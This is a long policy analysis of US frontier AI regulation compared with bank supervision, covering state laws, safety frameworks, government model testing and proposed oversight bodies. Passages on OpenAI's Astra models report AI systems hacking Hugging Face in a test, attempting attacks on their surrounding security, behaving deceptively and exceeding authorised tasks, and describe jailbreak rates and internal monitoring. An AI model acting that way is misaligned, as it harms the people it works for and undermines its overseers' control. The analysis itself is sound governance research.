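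This spending shows what the donors wanted, but it is weak evidence of why the laws changed. The donors announced Leading the Future less than two weeks before lawmakers amended SB 53, so it can explain little of what happened in California. It could have affected New York's negotiations later that year, since politicians may respond to the threat of an expensive campaign before any advertisements run. But governors and legislators had other reasons to want a lighter law, including fear of driving AI companies away.

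Companies can also influence the law by shaping lawmakers' ideas of what a sensible law looks like. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts gave their impressions, not measurements of the industry's effect, and were interviewed before these laws passed. But the laws fit the description of agenda-setting, since developers invented the safety framework as a voluntary practice, and the California and New York legislatures both described it as an industry best practice when they made it compulsory.

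### Federal pressure on the states

Some companies want matching state laws to become a national standard. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that Illinois legislators pursued such a standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". Uniform laws are cheaper for companies to follow, but a state that wants a stricter law then has to justify the difference.

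The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also outlined limits on federal funding for states with AI laws his administration considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would replace state ones.

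The administration became more concerned about safety in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, but its June order made participation voluntary.

A weak federal law that overrode the states would help developers more than being able to choose their regulator helped American banks, because it would remove the state regulators altogether. All three state laws already let developers meet certain duties by following equivalent federal requirements, though Illinois accepts federal requirements only if they include independent audits. But that condition does not bind Congress, which could pre-empt the Illinois audit requirement without replacing it.

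### Weak laws or the only possible laws?

On one reading of this history, companies accepted laws that required what they already did, and got most of the costlier provisions removed. CSIS's comparison of state bills supports this reading, finding that the strictest proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. If so, the companies' support is a warning sign, and the laws may make stricter ones less likely by letting politicians say they have dealt with the problem.

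The other reading is that no law would have passed without some companies' consent. In 2024, after strong opposition from the industry, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. That bill was stricter and required audits and the ability to shut a model down. A year later he signed SB 53. His veto message had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models, yet SB 53 also covers only models trained with enormous compute and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. This suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to the outcome than his objection to size thresholds, though the expert report he commissioned after the veto may also have changed his mind.

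Illinois is the best case for comparing the two readings. It passed a stricter law, which requires audits, with two leading developers in favour and much of the industry against it. This weakens the claim that California and New York had to give up audits, but doesn't refute it, because Illinois acted later, when two states already had similar laws and Mythos had made the risks more prominent. The two developers also accepted a fairly undemanding form of audit, in which they choose the auditor and write most of the standard.

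Industry pressure therefore probably weakened the California and New York laws, while support from some developers made it easier to pass any law. At most, this looks like what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, since the public still learns more about developers' safety practices than it would without the laws. A better test of the companies' support will come when a state tries to add duties they don't already meet, or when California's Department of Technology recommends a change in who has to comply.

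## Capability tiers that AI developers set and measure

The American state laws make the largest developers publish safety frameworks but leave most of the contents to them. A framework sorts models into tiers by what they can do. The developer names the dangerous abilities, decides what level of each calls for stronger safeguards, tests its models against those levels, and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. American banks, by contrast, report their assets against thresholds that Congress and regulators chose.

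### Biological weapons in two frameworks

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists what these policies share. They commonly include conditions for halting development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. They also state an intention to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate their abilities. A model can fail a task because testers gave it too little time or poor tools, so a developer that tests half-heartedly can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything.

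The thresholds are written descriptions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) each have two for biological and chemical weapons.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of weapon | "High": the model meaningfully helps novices to create known threats |
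| Higher threshold | The model significantly helps with novel weapons that could do even more damage | "Critical": the model helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without human help |
| Main consequence | Anthropic explains the risk and its safeguards in a published report | At High, safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk before release; at Critical, they must also do so during development |
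| Who decides | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |

A threshold of this kind describes the danger itself, unlike one based on training compute. But "significant help" can't be measured the way a bank's assets can, and in that respect a capability threshold is closer to a principle than to the $10 billion line in American bank law. Developers also can't test for it directly, since that would mean watching people try to make a weapon. Testers use substitutes, such as exams, planning exercises and laboratory work with harmless organisms, and somebody then has to judge what the results imply.

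In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not crossed the higher biology threshold, though it already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that capability tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His worry is fair, because the higher tier is only useful if the developer notices that a model belongs there before many people have access to it.

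### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next set of safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. Outside reviewers will examine some of the reports. An appendix contains commitments that depend on what competitors do.

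Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a response to more than two years of experience. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful company paused while others carried on. It had also found that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold.

Both reasons are partly persuasive. A pause by one company does little about models that its competitors release, and outsiders may learn more from a risk report than from a promise whose conditions nobody can verify. But the old commitment limited what Anthropic could do even when that conflicted with its commercial interests, whereas a reporting requirement mainly obliges it to explain its decisions. Anthropic also gave up the commitment as its models became more capable, when keeping it was most likely to require a sacrifice.

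In May 2025, shortly before first applying its third level of safeguards to a model, Anthropic had already narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The timing was convenient, but the change may have been realistic, because such insiders are very hard to stop. Still, a bank that found a capital requirement unrealistic would have had to persuade a regulator to change it, while Anthropic could make the change without outside approval. Anthropic has kept revising the policy since February, and by July it had reached version 3.4.

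OpenAI has also changed its framework. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause in the April 2025 version that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions for doing so include a public announcement and a check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. If OpenAI used the clause, its requirements would still depend partly on the safeguards of its least careful competitor.

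The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the risks with their own thresholds. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, included risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice lists the same four risks. Regulation seems to have restored a category that OpenAI had removed from its voluntary framework, which suggests that even a broadly worded legal duty can stop a developer from choosing for itself which risks to cover.

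### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI's cyber tiers had a much harder test in 2026. In December 2025, the company was preparing for each new model to reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Axios described the tier above, Critical, as the level at which models are unsafe to release. Nine months later, OpenAI released a model at the Critical level.

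| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyberattack |
| July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face during a test |
| 7 August | OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a coming model, Astra |
| 18 August | It reported a two-week pause in some training and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
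| 28 August | It restarted a large run that it had held back |
| 1 September | It concluded that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | It began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra |

A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, Astra also broke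 out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

The rating still required judgement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that Astra solved none of the hardest group. A company looking for reasons to avoid the Critical label could have emphasised that last result, but OpenAI announced the label itself, before it was certain that the label applied.

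The tier changed how OpenAI used and released Astra. On 7 August the company extended its monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools. It also required the strictest security for work on the model, and many research tasks stopped until they could meet that requirement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If a reviewer could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, staff were expected to pause the activity. At release, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

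The pause in training is harder to credit to the tier, because OpenAI began it after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, the first model it rated Critical. Under the framework, the duty to control risks during development started only at Critical, so it did not cover models below that threshold, one of which did serious damage. OpenAI also admitted that it had not been monitoring all training and testing that involved tools.

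OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying it could not rule out Critical abilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get it first and paying customers "in the coming days". The framework allowed this because it required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model only until it had specified adequate safeguards. It did not define those safeguards in advance, so OpenAI had to write the standard when it already had a finished product to release.

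OpenAI then concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but the framework does not specify what jailbreak success rate would have been too high. Jailbreaks are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. OpenAI reports that in tests with them, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including automatic filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts.

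Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework as its models approached the top tier. OpenAI did not appear to have published the new version by early December. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

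### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

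This is better evidence of restraint than the delays to Astra, because OpenAI gave up a product. But it is weaker evidence for capability tiers, because the model failed on how it behaved, and a tier based on ability alone would have treated it much like its predecessor. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the model, since customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. A harder test of a developer's standards is a model that works well for paying customers but is dangerous to other people.

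### What government testers see

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after release. The government has since renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release. Both bodies depend on developers for access, and the voluntary federal scheme of June 2026 did not change that.

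The testers have considerable access. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given the two institutes versions of its systems with safeguards removed, as well as internal information about how its filters worked. Testers need versions without safeguards because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. The same month, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one working day.

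CAISI and AISI cannot stop a release. They can report a problem, but the company decides whether to fix it, delay the model or go ahead. A developer has good reason to fix a flaw that attackers could exploit the following week, but less reason to accept a finding that the whole model is too dangerous, because accepting it would cost far more and the developer could more easily dispute it.

AISI's most demanding published test supports OpenAI's own rating. From 10 to 13 November, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had strong security and, unlike earlier ones, no planted way in.

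| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives these figures and reports that AISI thought they supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. The network had no active defenders, and a configuration error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), also cautions that the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards. The results therefore show what the models can do, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards stop the public from using those capabilities.

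AISI published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release. OpenAI may have known them earlier, but its customers and other governments did not. The test also has little room left to measure improvement, because no model can have a higher success rate than one that succeeds every time. AISI will need a harder network to measure the next increase, and this one lasted for a single round of testing.

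AISI and OpenAI have published results on the safety of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour that are difficult to reconcile. Before release, OpenAI described the model as its most aligned to date. OpenAI had run tests that deliberately gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

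Both results could be right, because the tests tempted the model in different ways. OpenAI had designed its tests around the Hugging Face incident, which its staff had just spent weeks studying, and a model can improve on the failure its developer has in mind without improving on others. An outside tester was useful here because it tested something different, but it published its results only after the model was on sale.

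### Internal models without defaults

Banks that calculate capital with their own models also measure their own risk, and German banks reported lower default probabilities when the figures counted towards capital. AI developers have a similar incentive to misreport, though probably more about their safeguards than their models' capabilities. Unlike a bank, which gains by making a loan look safe, a developer can gain from making a model look powerful, since customers want capable models and a Critical rating advertises capability. It would gain more by overstating how well its safeguards work, because whether it can sell the model depends on that judgement.

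Outsiders can check measurements of a model's capabilities fairly well. AISI ran its own test of Astra's cyber abilities and reached a similar view to OpenAI's. Outsiders can partly check the safeguards by attacking them, although a failed attack shows only that those testers did not find a way through. Nobody can yet check the most important number, the chance that a released model contributes to a catastrophe.

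Loans are different because borrowers default every year, so Behn and colleagues could check German banks' estimates against actual defaults. For catastrophes, the comparison would rest on counting years in which nothing happened. If *p* is the yearly chance that a model in use contributes to one, and *n* is the number of models multiplied by the years each is in use, then:

chance of a clean record = (1 − *p*)^*n*

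Suppose developers estimate *p* at 1 in 1,000 and the true value is 1 in 100. Ten companies with two models each would accumulate 100 model-years in five years. The chance of a clean record over that period would be about 90% if the developers were right and 37% if they had understated the risk tenfold, so a clean record would be weak evidence for their estimate. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 model-years with a clean record, and by then data from the early models would be of little use for judging the current ones.

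Bank regulators have a similar problem. The Basel formula is meant to cover losses in the worst year in a thousand, and nobody has a thousand years of data to test it. But regulators set that part of the formula themselves, and banks supply only figures that can eventually be checked against ordinary loan losses, whereas AI developers also supply the judgement about the extreme event.

Smaller failures give some evidence. The Hugging Face incident immediately showed that OpenAI's containment was weaker than the company had believed, as a day of unexpectedly large losses exposes a bad trading model. But a developer can fix the weaknesses that small incidents reveal and still be wrong about a kind of failure that has never happened. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) accepts part of this argument. It proposes structured safety documents before any frontier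 training run continues, but treats the rigour of aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

Banks must also meet a leverage ratio, and in many countries an output floor, however low their own risk estimates are. Neither safety framework has an equivalent backstop, such as a limit that applies however confident the developer is in its safeguards. Anthropic's promise to pause was not quite a backstop either, since Anthropic decided when the promise's conditions applied. A backstop would be harder to design for AI, because capital absorbs losses from almost any cause, and no single safeguard works as broadly against the harm an AI model might do.

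### Voluntary supervision again

The testing agreements share the main weakness of the SEC's programme for investment banks, which is that firms can leave. They are weaker still because CAISI and AISI have no minimum level of safety to apply, whereas the SEC had capital and liquidity levels. The banks also had more to lose by leaving. An AI developer that stopped cooperating would lose expert testing and some credibility, and might make compulsory testing more likely, but it could still release its models in the United States.

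AISI has done its work better than the SEC did. The SEC fell behind on its inspections, whereas AISI built a difficult test, ran it within days and published uncomfortable results. AISI does not depend on developers for fees, but it does need them for access to unreleased models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Its September findings about GPT-6 Astra show that it will still publish criticism.

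A voluntary arrangement may also give testers more access than a compulsory one would, at least at first. Developers have handed over models without safeguards, which they might have fought in court to withhold from a regulator that could fine them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release, so at least one developer sees some benefit in them. The SEC's programme showed its weakness when the supervisor needed to demand something that firms badly wanted to refuse, and OpenAI's cooperation has not yet faced that situation. The December results covered only OpenAI's models. AISI expects to test other developers' frontier models in future, but it will need their consent for testing before release.

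## Proposals to borrow from bank regulation for AI

Some recent proposals would replace voluntary testing with compulsory oversight, and several copy institutions from finance. In early December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. But there is still little agreement on who should write the standards or which companies should have to follow them.

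### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that lawmakers begin mostly with broad duties. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers meet them, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. Over time, more of the duties would become rules.

These proposals address how specific the requirement for each safety practice should be and who should specify it. Rules suit practices that regulators understand well, while principles suit those that are still changing.

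Testing models for dangerous cyber abilities calls for both detailed rules and broader principles. The best test changes quickly, and AISI's hardest simulated network lasted for only one round of testing, so a law that named a particular test would soon be out of date. But a law could already require developers to test a model before using it internally, give outside testers a version without safeguards, and keep full records. Developers could propose the test itself, since they know their models best, and the regulator could reject one that was too easy.

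Kaplow's comparison of costs supports this division. Suppose twelve developers each release five models a year, so a testing requirement applies 60 times a year. If a detailed protocol costs $5 million more to write than a broad duty and saves $50,000 per release, it pays for itself after 100 releases, or 20 months. A testing protocol that models outgrow within a year would therefore not be worth writing, but a record-keeping rule with the same costs and savings would be, because it could last for a decade.

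Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The FSA's experience suggests that judging a company's practices is also hard. The FSA team supervising RBS was too small to examine the bank's loans, so it mostly discussed controls with managers. Schuett and colleagues propose combining principles with close oversight to prevent this, but lawmakers can pass a broad duty years before regulators have recruited the people to enforce it. The proposed later move to rules could also stall, as the FSA's reform of its liquidity regime did in 2004.

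### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as firms, as governments do with banks, rather than model by model. The duties could begin when a firm's annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing power, reaches a set level. The paper counts between five and ten American firms at the frontier.

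Their case against compute thresholds rests partly on OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. They also expect training compute to become harder to define. For example, a developer that restarts a failed training run from an earlier point could either count or exclude the wasted computation. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to invent a better design for one below it. Two states with the same threshold could treat these cases differently, and developers would prefer the interpretation that exempted their models.

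Company-wide duties could also cover matters that have little to do with any one model, such as protecting research secrets and stopping employees from sabotaging safety systems. These duties could have covered the tests in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, whether or not those models were on the market.

For a start-up that earns $200 million a year but spends $1 billion of its investors' money, a spending trigger would work better than the revenue test in the American state laws. The start-up could still avoid the trigger if a technology company supplied it with chips at a large discount, because it would then report less spending for the same amount of computing. The regulator would need to count those chips at their market price.

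The main objection is that small firms would escape the rules. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects a given ability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, an ability that costs $500 million to develop today would cost $5 million in two years, well below any trigger meant for the largest companies. Ball argues for concentrating on the frontier because dangerous abilities are likely to appear there first, which gives the government a preview of what many others will soon have. That preview helps with software flaws, which companies can fix in the meantime, but much less with biological weapons.

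Open models are a harder problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, others can remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers. Supervising the developer then does little to control how people use the model. Ball says the solution is unclear, and in 2025 thought the benefits of open models probably still outweighed the added risk.

Bank regulators have had a similar problem with firms outside their authority, such as American investment banks and money market funds. Regulators can extend oversight to such firms one at a time, but American regulators did this with the insurer AIG only in 2013, five years after it received an emergency loan.

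### A FINRA for AI

The proposal with the most political support comes from securities regulation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Thomas (2026) explains how it works in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. More than 3,000 firms must belong to FINRA, and their fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. It can fine a firm or permanently bar it from trading. The SEC can reject FINRA's rules, and firms can appeal FINRA's decisions to the SEC and then to a federal court.

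In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Developers would at first share models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from the outset (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

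*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives a more detailed plan. Any American company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ FLOP would have to join an industry self-regulatory body. The government supervisor would set that threshold, because members would otherwise use it to keep out rivals or exempt themselves. The supervisor could also order the body to write a rule by a deadline, and impose its own rule if the result was inadequate.

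Compulsory membership would correct the main weakness of the SEC's programme for investment banks, which firms could leave. Funding the body is a harder problem. The OTS relied on Washington Mutual for a large share of its fees, and a body with only a dozen members could depend even more on its largest. Thomas would therefore charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, so that no single developer could threaten much of the body's income.

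Independent directors would outnumber industry directors on the board by two or three, but a new independent director would need the approval of most directors in each group. Thomas wants directors whom the industry respects, but this rule would also let developers block anyone they expected to be strict.

The plan also needs an exemption from competition law so that rival developers can agree on safety standards. Thomas expects enforcement to stay strict because companies will want their rivals closely examined. This is plausible when a rule costs one company more than another, but if every developer would save money by dropping a test, none has a reason to complain. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on Nasdaq, a stock market that regulated itself, avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their margins wide. After the scandal the SEC required more outsiders on governing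 boards.

The White House circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's later reporting, attributes the stall to public opposition from the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies then began planning a self-regulatory body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would support testing before release, set standards for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models.

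Without a government supervisor or compulsory membership, this body would have less power over developers than the SEC had over the investment banks. If it accredited auditors, developers would also influence who was allowed to check them. Steele (2026) uses financial history to argue in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that such bodies can play only a narrow role. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups ask for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits.

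### Competing private certifiers

Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify that AI developers take proper care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants several bodies so that they can compete using different methods, since nobody yet knows which works best.

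If AI developers can choose their certifier, they may choose a lenient one. In banking, Countrywide moved to a supervisor it considered less intrusive, and competition between rating agencies seems to have worsened some ratings. Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $100 million a year to a developer. Meeting the standards costs $60 million with a strict certifier and $20 million with a lenient one. Both give the same protection, so the developer gains $40 million from the strict certifier and $80 million from the lenient one.

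The government could discourage this by withdrawing a lenient certifier's licence, which would end its clients' protection. In this example, the lenient certifier's yearly chance of losing its licence would have to exceed 40% before the developer preferred the strict one. To make that threat believable, officials would have to check the certifiers' work closely, which would require much of the expertise that private certifiers were meant to supply.

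Ball says the plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. In a version that Thomas describes, all members of a body can lose their protection if one has a safety failure, so developers have a reason to join a body with strict standards. Thomas points out that this incentive weakens if a body has very few members.

Protection from lawsuits is also a weak incentive to prevent the worst disasters. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so a developer with $50 billion has little more to fear from a $500 billion claim than from a $50 billion one. The protection is worth more to developers in cases of ordinary misuse, where the threat of lawsuits might have made them more careful anyway.

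### Examiners, pay and independence

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) makes the proposal closest to bank supervision. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to their facilities and models. Government agencies would set hazard levels and the safeguards required at each, and the examiners would check those safeguards while a model was still in development.

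Stationing examiners at AI developers would guard against a failure like the FSA's, which did not look at what RBS owned. It could also reproduce the deference that Beim found among supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. An examiner who spends every day with a developer's safety team may come to share its view of which risks are acceptable. The government could regularly rotate examiners or have a second agency repeat some of their work, as federal and state examiners do at many American banks.

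The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that also draws lessons for AI from UK finance, stresses that a regulator needs independence and resources. The FSA was short of both before the crisis.

Resources are an even greater problem in AI than in banking because engineers' salaries are so high. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay. A hundred such engineers would cost $100 million, less than a tenth of FINRA's budget. The industry could easily afford expert supervision if the law let the supervisor pay these salaries.

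Independence is also hard to guarantee in the United States, where the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas treats this as a reason to prefer a private body, whose directors the president could not remove. But the government agency supervising that body would still be under political control, and if it wanted to help the industry, it could approve weak rules.

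### Early warning across the industry

Macroprudential regulation deals with risks that build up across many firms at once. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes applying it to models that developers use internally. The plan would start as a voluntary pilot, which a later law could make compulsory.

Under one proposal, developers and outside testers would report dangerous abilities and security failures to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would send each report to a group of experts that already had a response plan, such as cutting off the model's network access. It would also look for connections between reports, such as the same jailbreak working on two companies' models. Having plans ready might prevent delays like those at Silicon Valley Bank, but only if someone has the power to make developers carry them out.

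Mehta would also set safeguards using three measures inspired by bank capital rules. The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. Mehta gives the example of an internal research model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with autonomy of 0.70 and reach of 0.15, which gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. The developer has disclosed little, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25, and the regulator uses these upper figures.

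| Measure | Example model | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute-at-risk | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Top tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Weighted hours of adversarial testing | 588 | At least 1,000 in the top tier |
| Consistency of safe behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.62 | At least 0.75 in the top tier |

The testing measure gives less weight to testers who are not independent or have limited access. The 1,200 hours that the developer's own staff spent on the model count as only 360. Because the model falls short of both minimums, the developer must restrict its network access and may not give it more users or tools until outsiders have evaluated it. Using the upper estimates also gives developers a reason to disclose more, whereas under Basel II a bank could benefit from uncertainty by choosing an optimistic estimate.

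The score is still easy to influence. Lowering the upper estimate of reach from 0.25 to 0.19 would reduce the score to about 4.8 × 10²⁵ and take the model out of the top tier. Mehta expects this kind of gaming and proposes standard tables for assigning the numbers, with outside audits, much as the output floor limits banks' models.

The relative scale is a more basic problem. If a competitor deployed a model with twice the industry's previous highest reach, the example model's upper estimate would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. Its score would drop to about 3.2 × 10²⁵, even though the model had not changed and the industry had become more exposed.

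Mehta would also tighten requirements when AI abilities were advancing quickly across the industry and relax them when progress slowed. Bank regulators do something similar with capital, which banks build up during a lending boom and can use to cover losses afterwards. Relaxing AI safeguards has no such benefit, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous when progress is slow. Mehta makes a better, political argument that rules which are visibly relaxed at times are more likely to survive a change of government.

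### Is AI too different from banking?

A sceptic could accept these designs and still doubt that banks are a useful comparison. A bank has a balance sheet that auditors can check, a central bank that can lend to it in a panic, and insured depositors, who have less reason to run. Regulators have also had centuries of bank failures to study. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, changes within months, and might cause irreversible harm.

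Mehta accepts much of this. AI has no accounting identity to audit, and no market continually prices a developer's risk as investors price a bank's. Mehta also raises the possibility that ratios and tiers borrowed from Basel would give false assurance by looking rigorous without measuring anything reliably. Mehta replies that the proposed measures are a starting point to test and correct in a pilot. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a government could be tempted to rely on the numbers before anyone had shown that they worked.

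Bank regulators also had poor measurements, as the cases of RBS and AIG showed. Finance was changing quickly before 2008, and banks and rating agencies had little data on the new kinds of securities they were handling. This is good evidence against the claim that bank regulators had an easy subject, but it is less reassuring about AI, because they often failed under these conditions. Regulators could at least correct many of their estimates later, when borrowers defaulted.

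Some of the differences between banking and AI make the banking lessons more important. American supervisors tended to act forcefully only after a bank had lost money. Governments could still limit the damage at that point, for example by putting capital into RBS or guaranteeing deposits at Silicon Valley Bank. Thomas argues that the worst AI harms could be irreversible and impossible to compensate, so waiting for proof would be much more dangerous. Fast change also makes delay more dangerous. A phase-in of more than a year gave Silicon Valley Bank time to take on most of its risk, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

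Deposit insurance gave the FDIC a financial reason to press the OTS for tougher action at Washington Mutual, although the OTS resisted. No public agency stands to lose money in the same way when an AI developer takes risks, so a lenient AI supervisor might face less pressure from other agencies.

Other differences between banks and AI developers weaken the lessons. AI has no equivalent of capital, so regulators can learn little from bank leverage limits about what limit to set on a model. The evidence on size thresholds comes from many banks that could stay below them by growing more slowly, whereas a leading AI developer could avoid a threshold only by giving up its best models. Having few developers should make supervision easier, as having six large banks did for Canada's regulator. But each developer would have more influence over its supervisor, and researchers would have too few firms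 to measure supervisors' leniency as they have done with banks.

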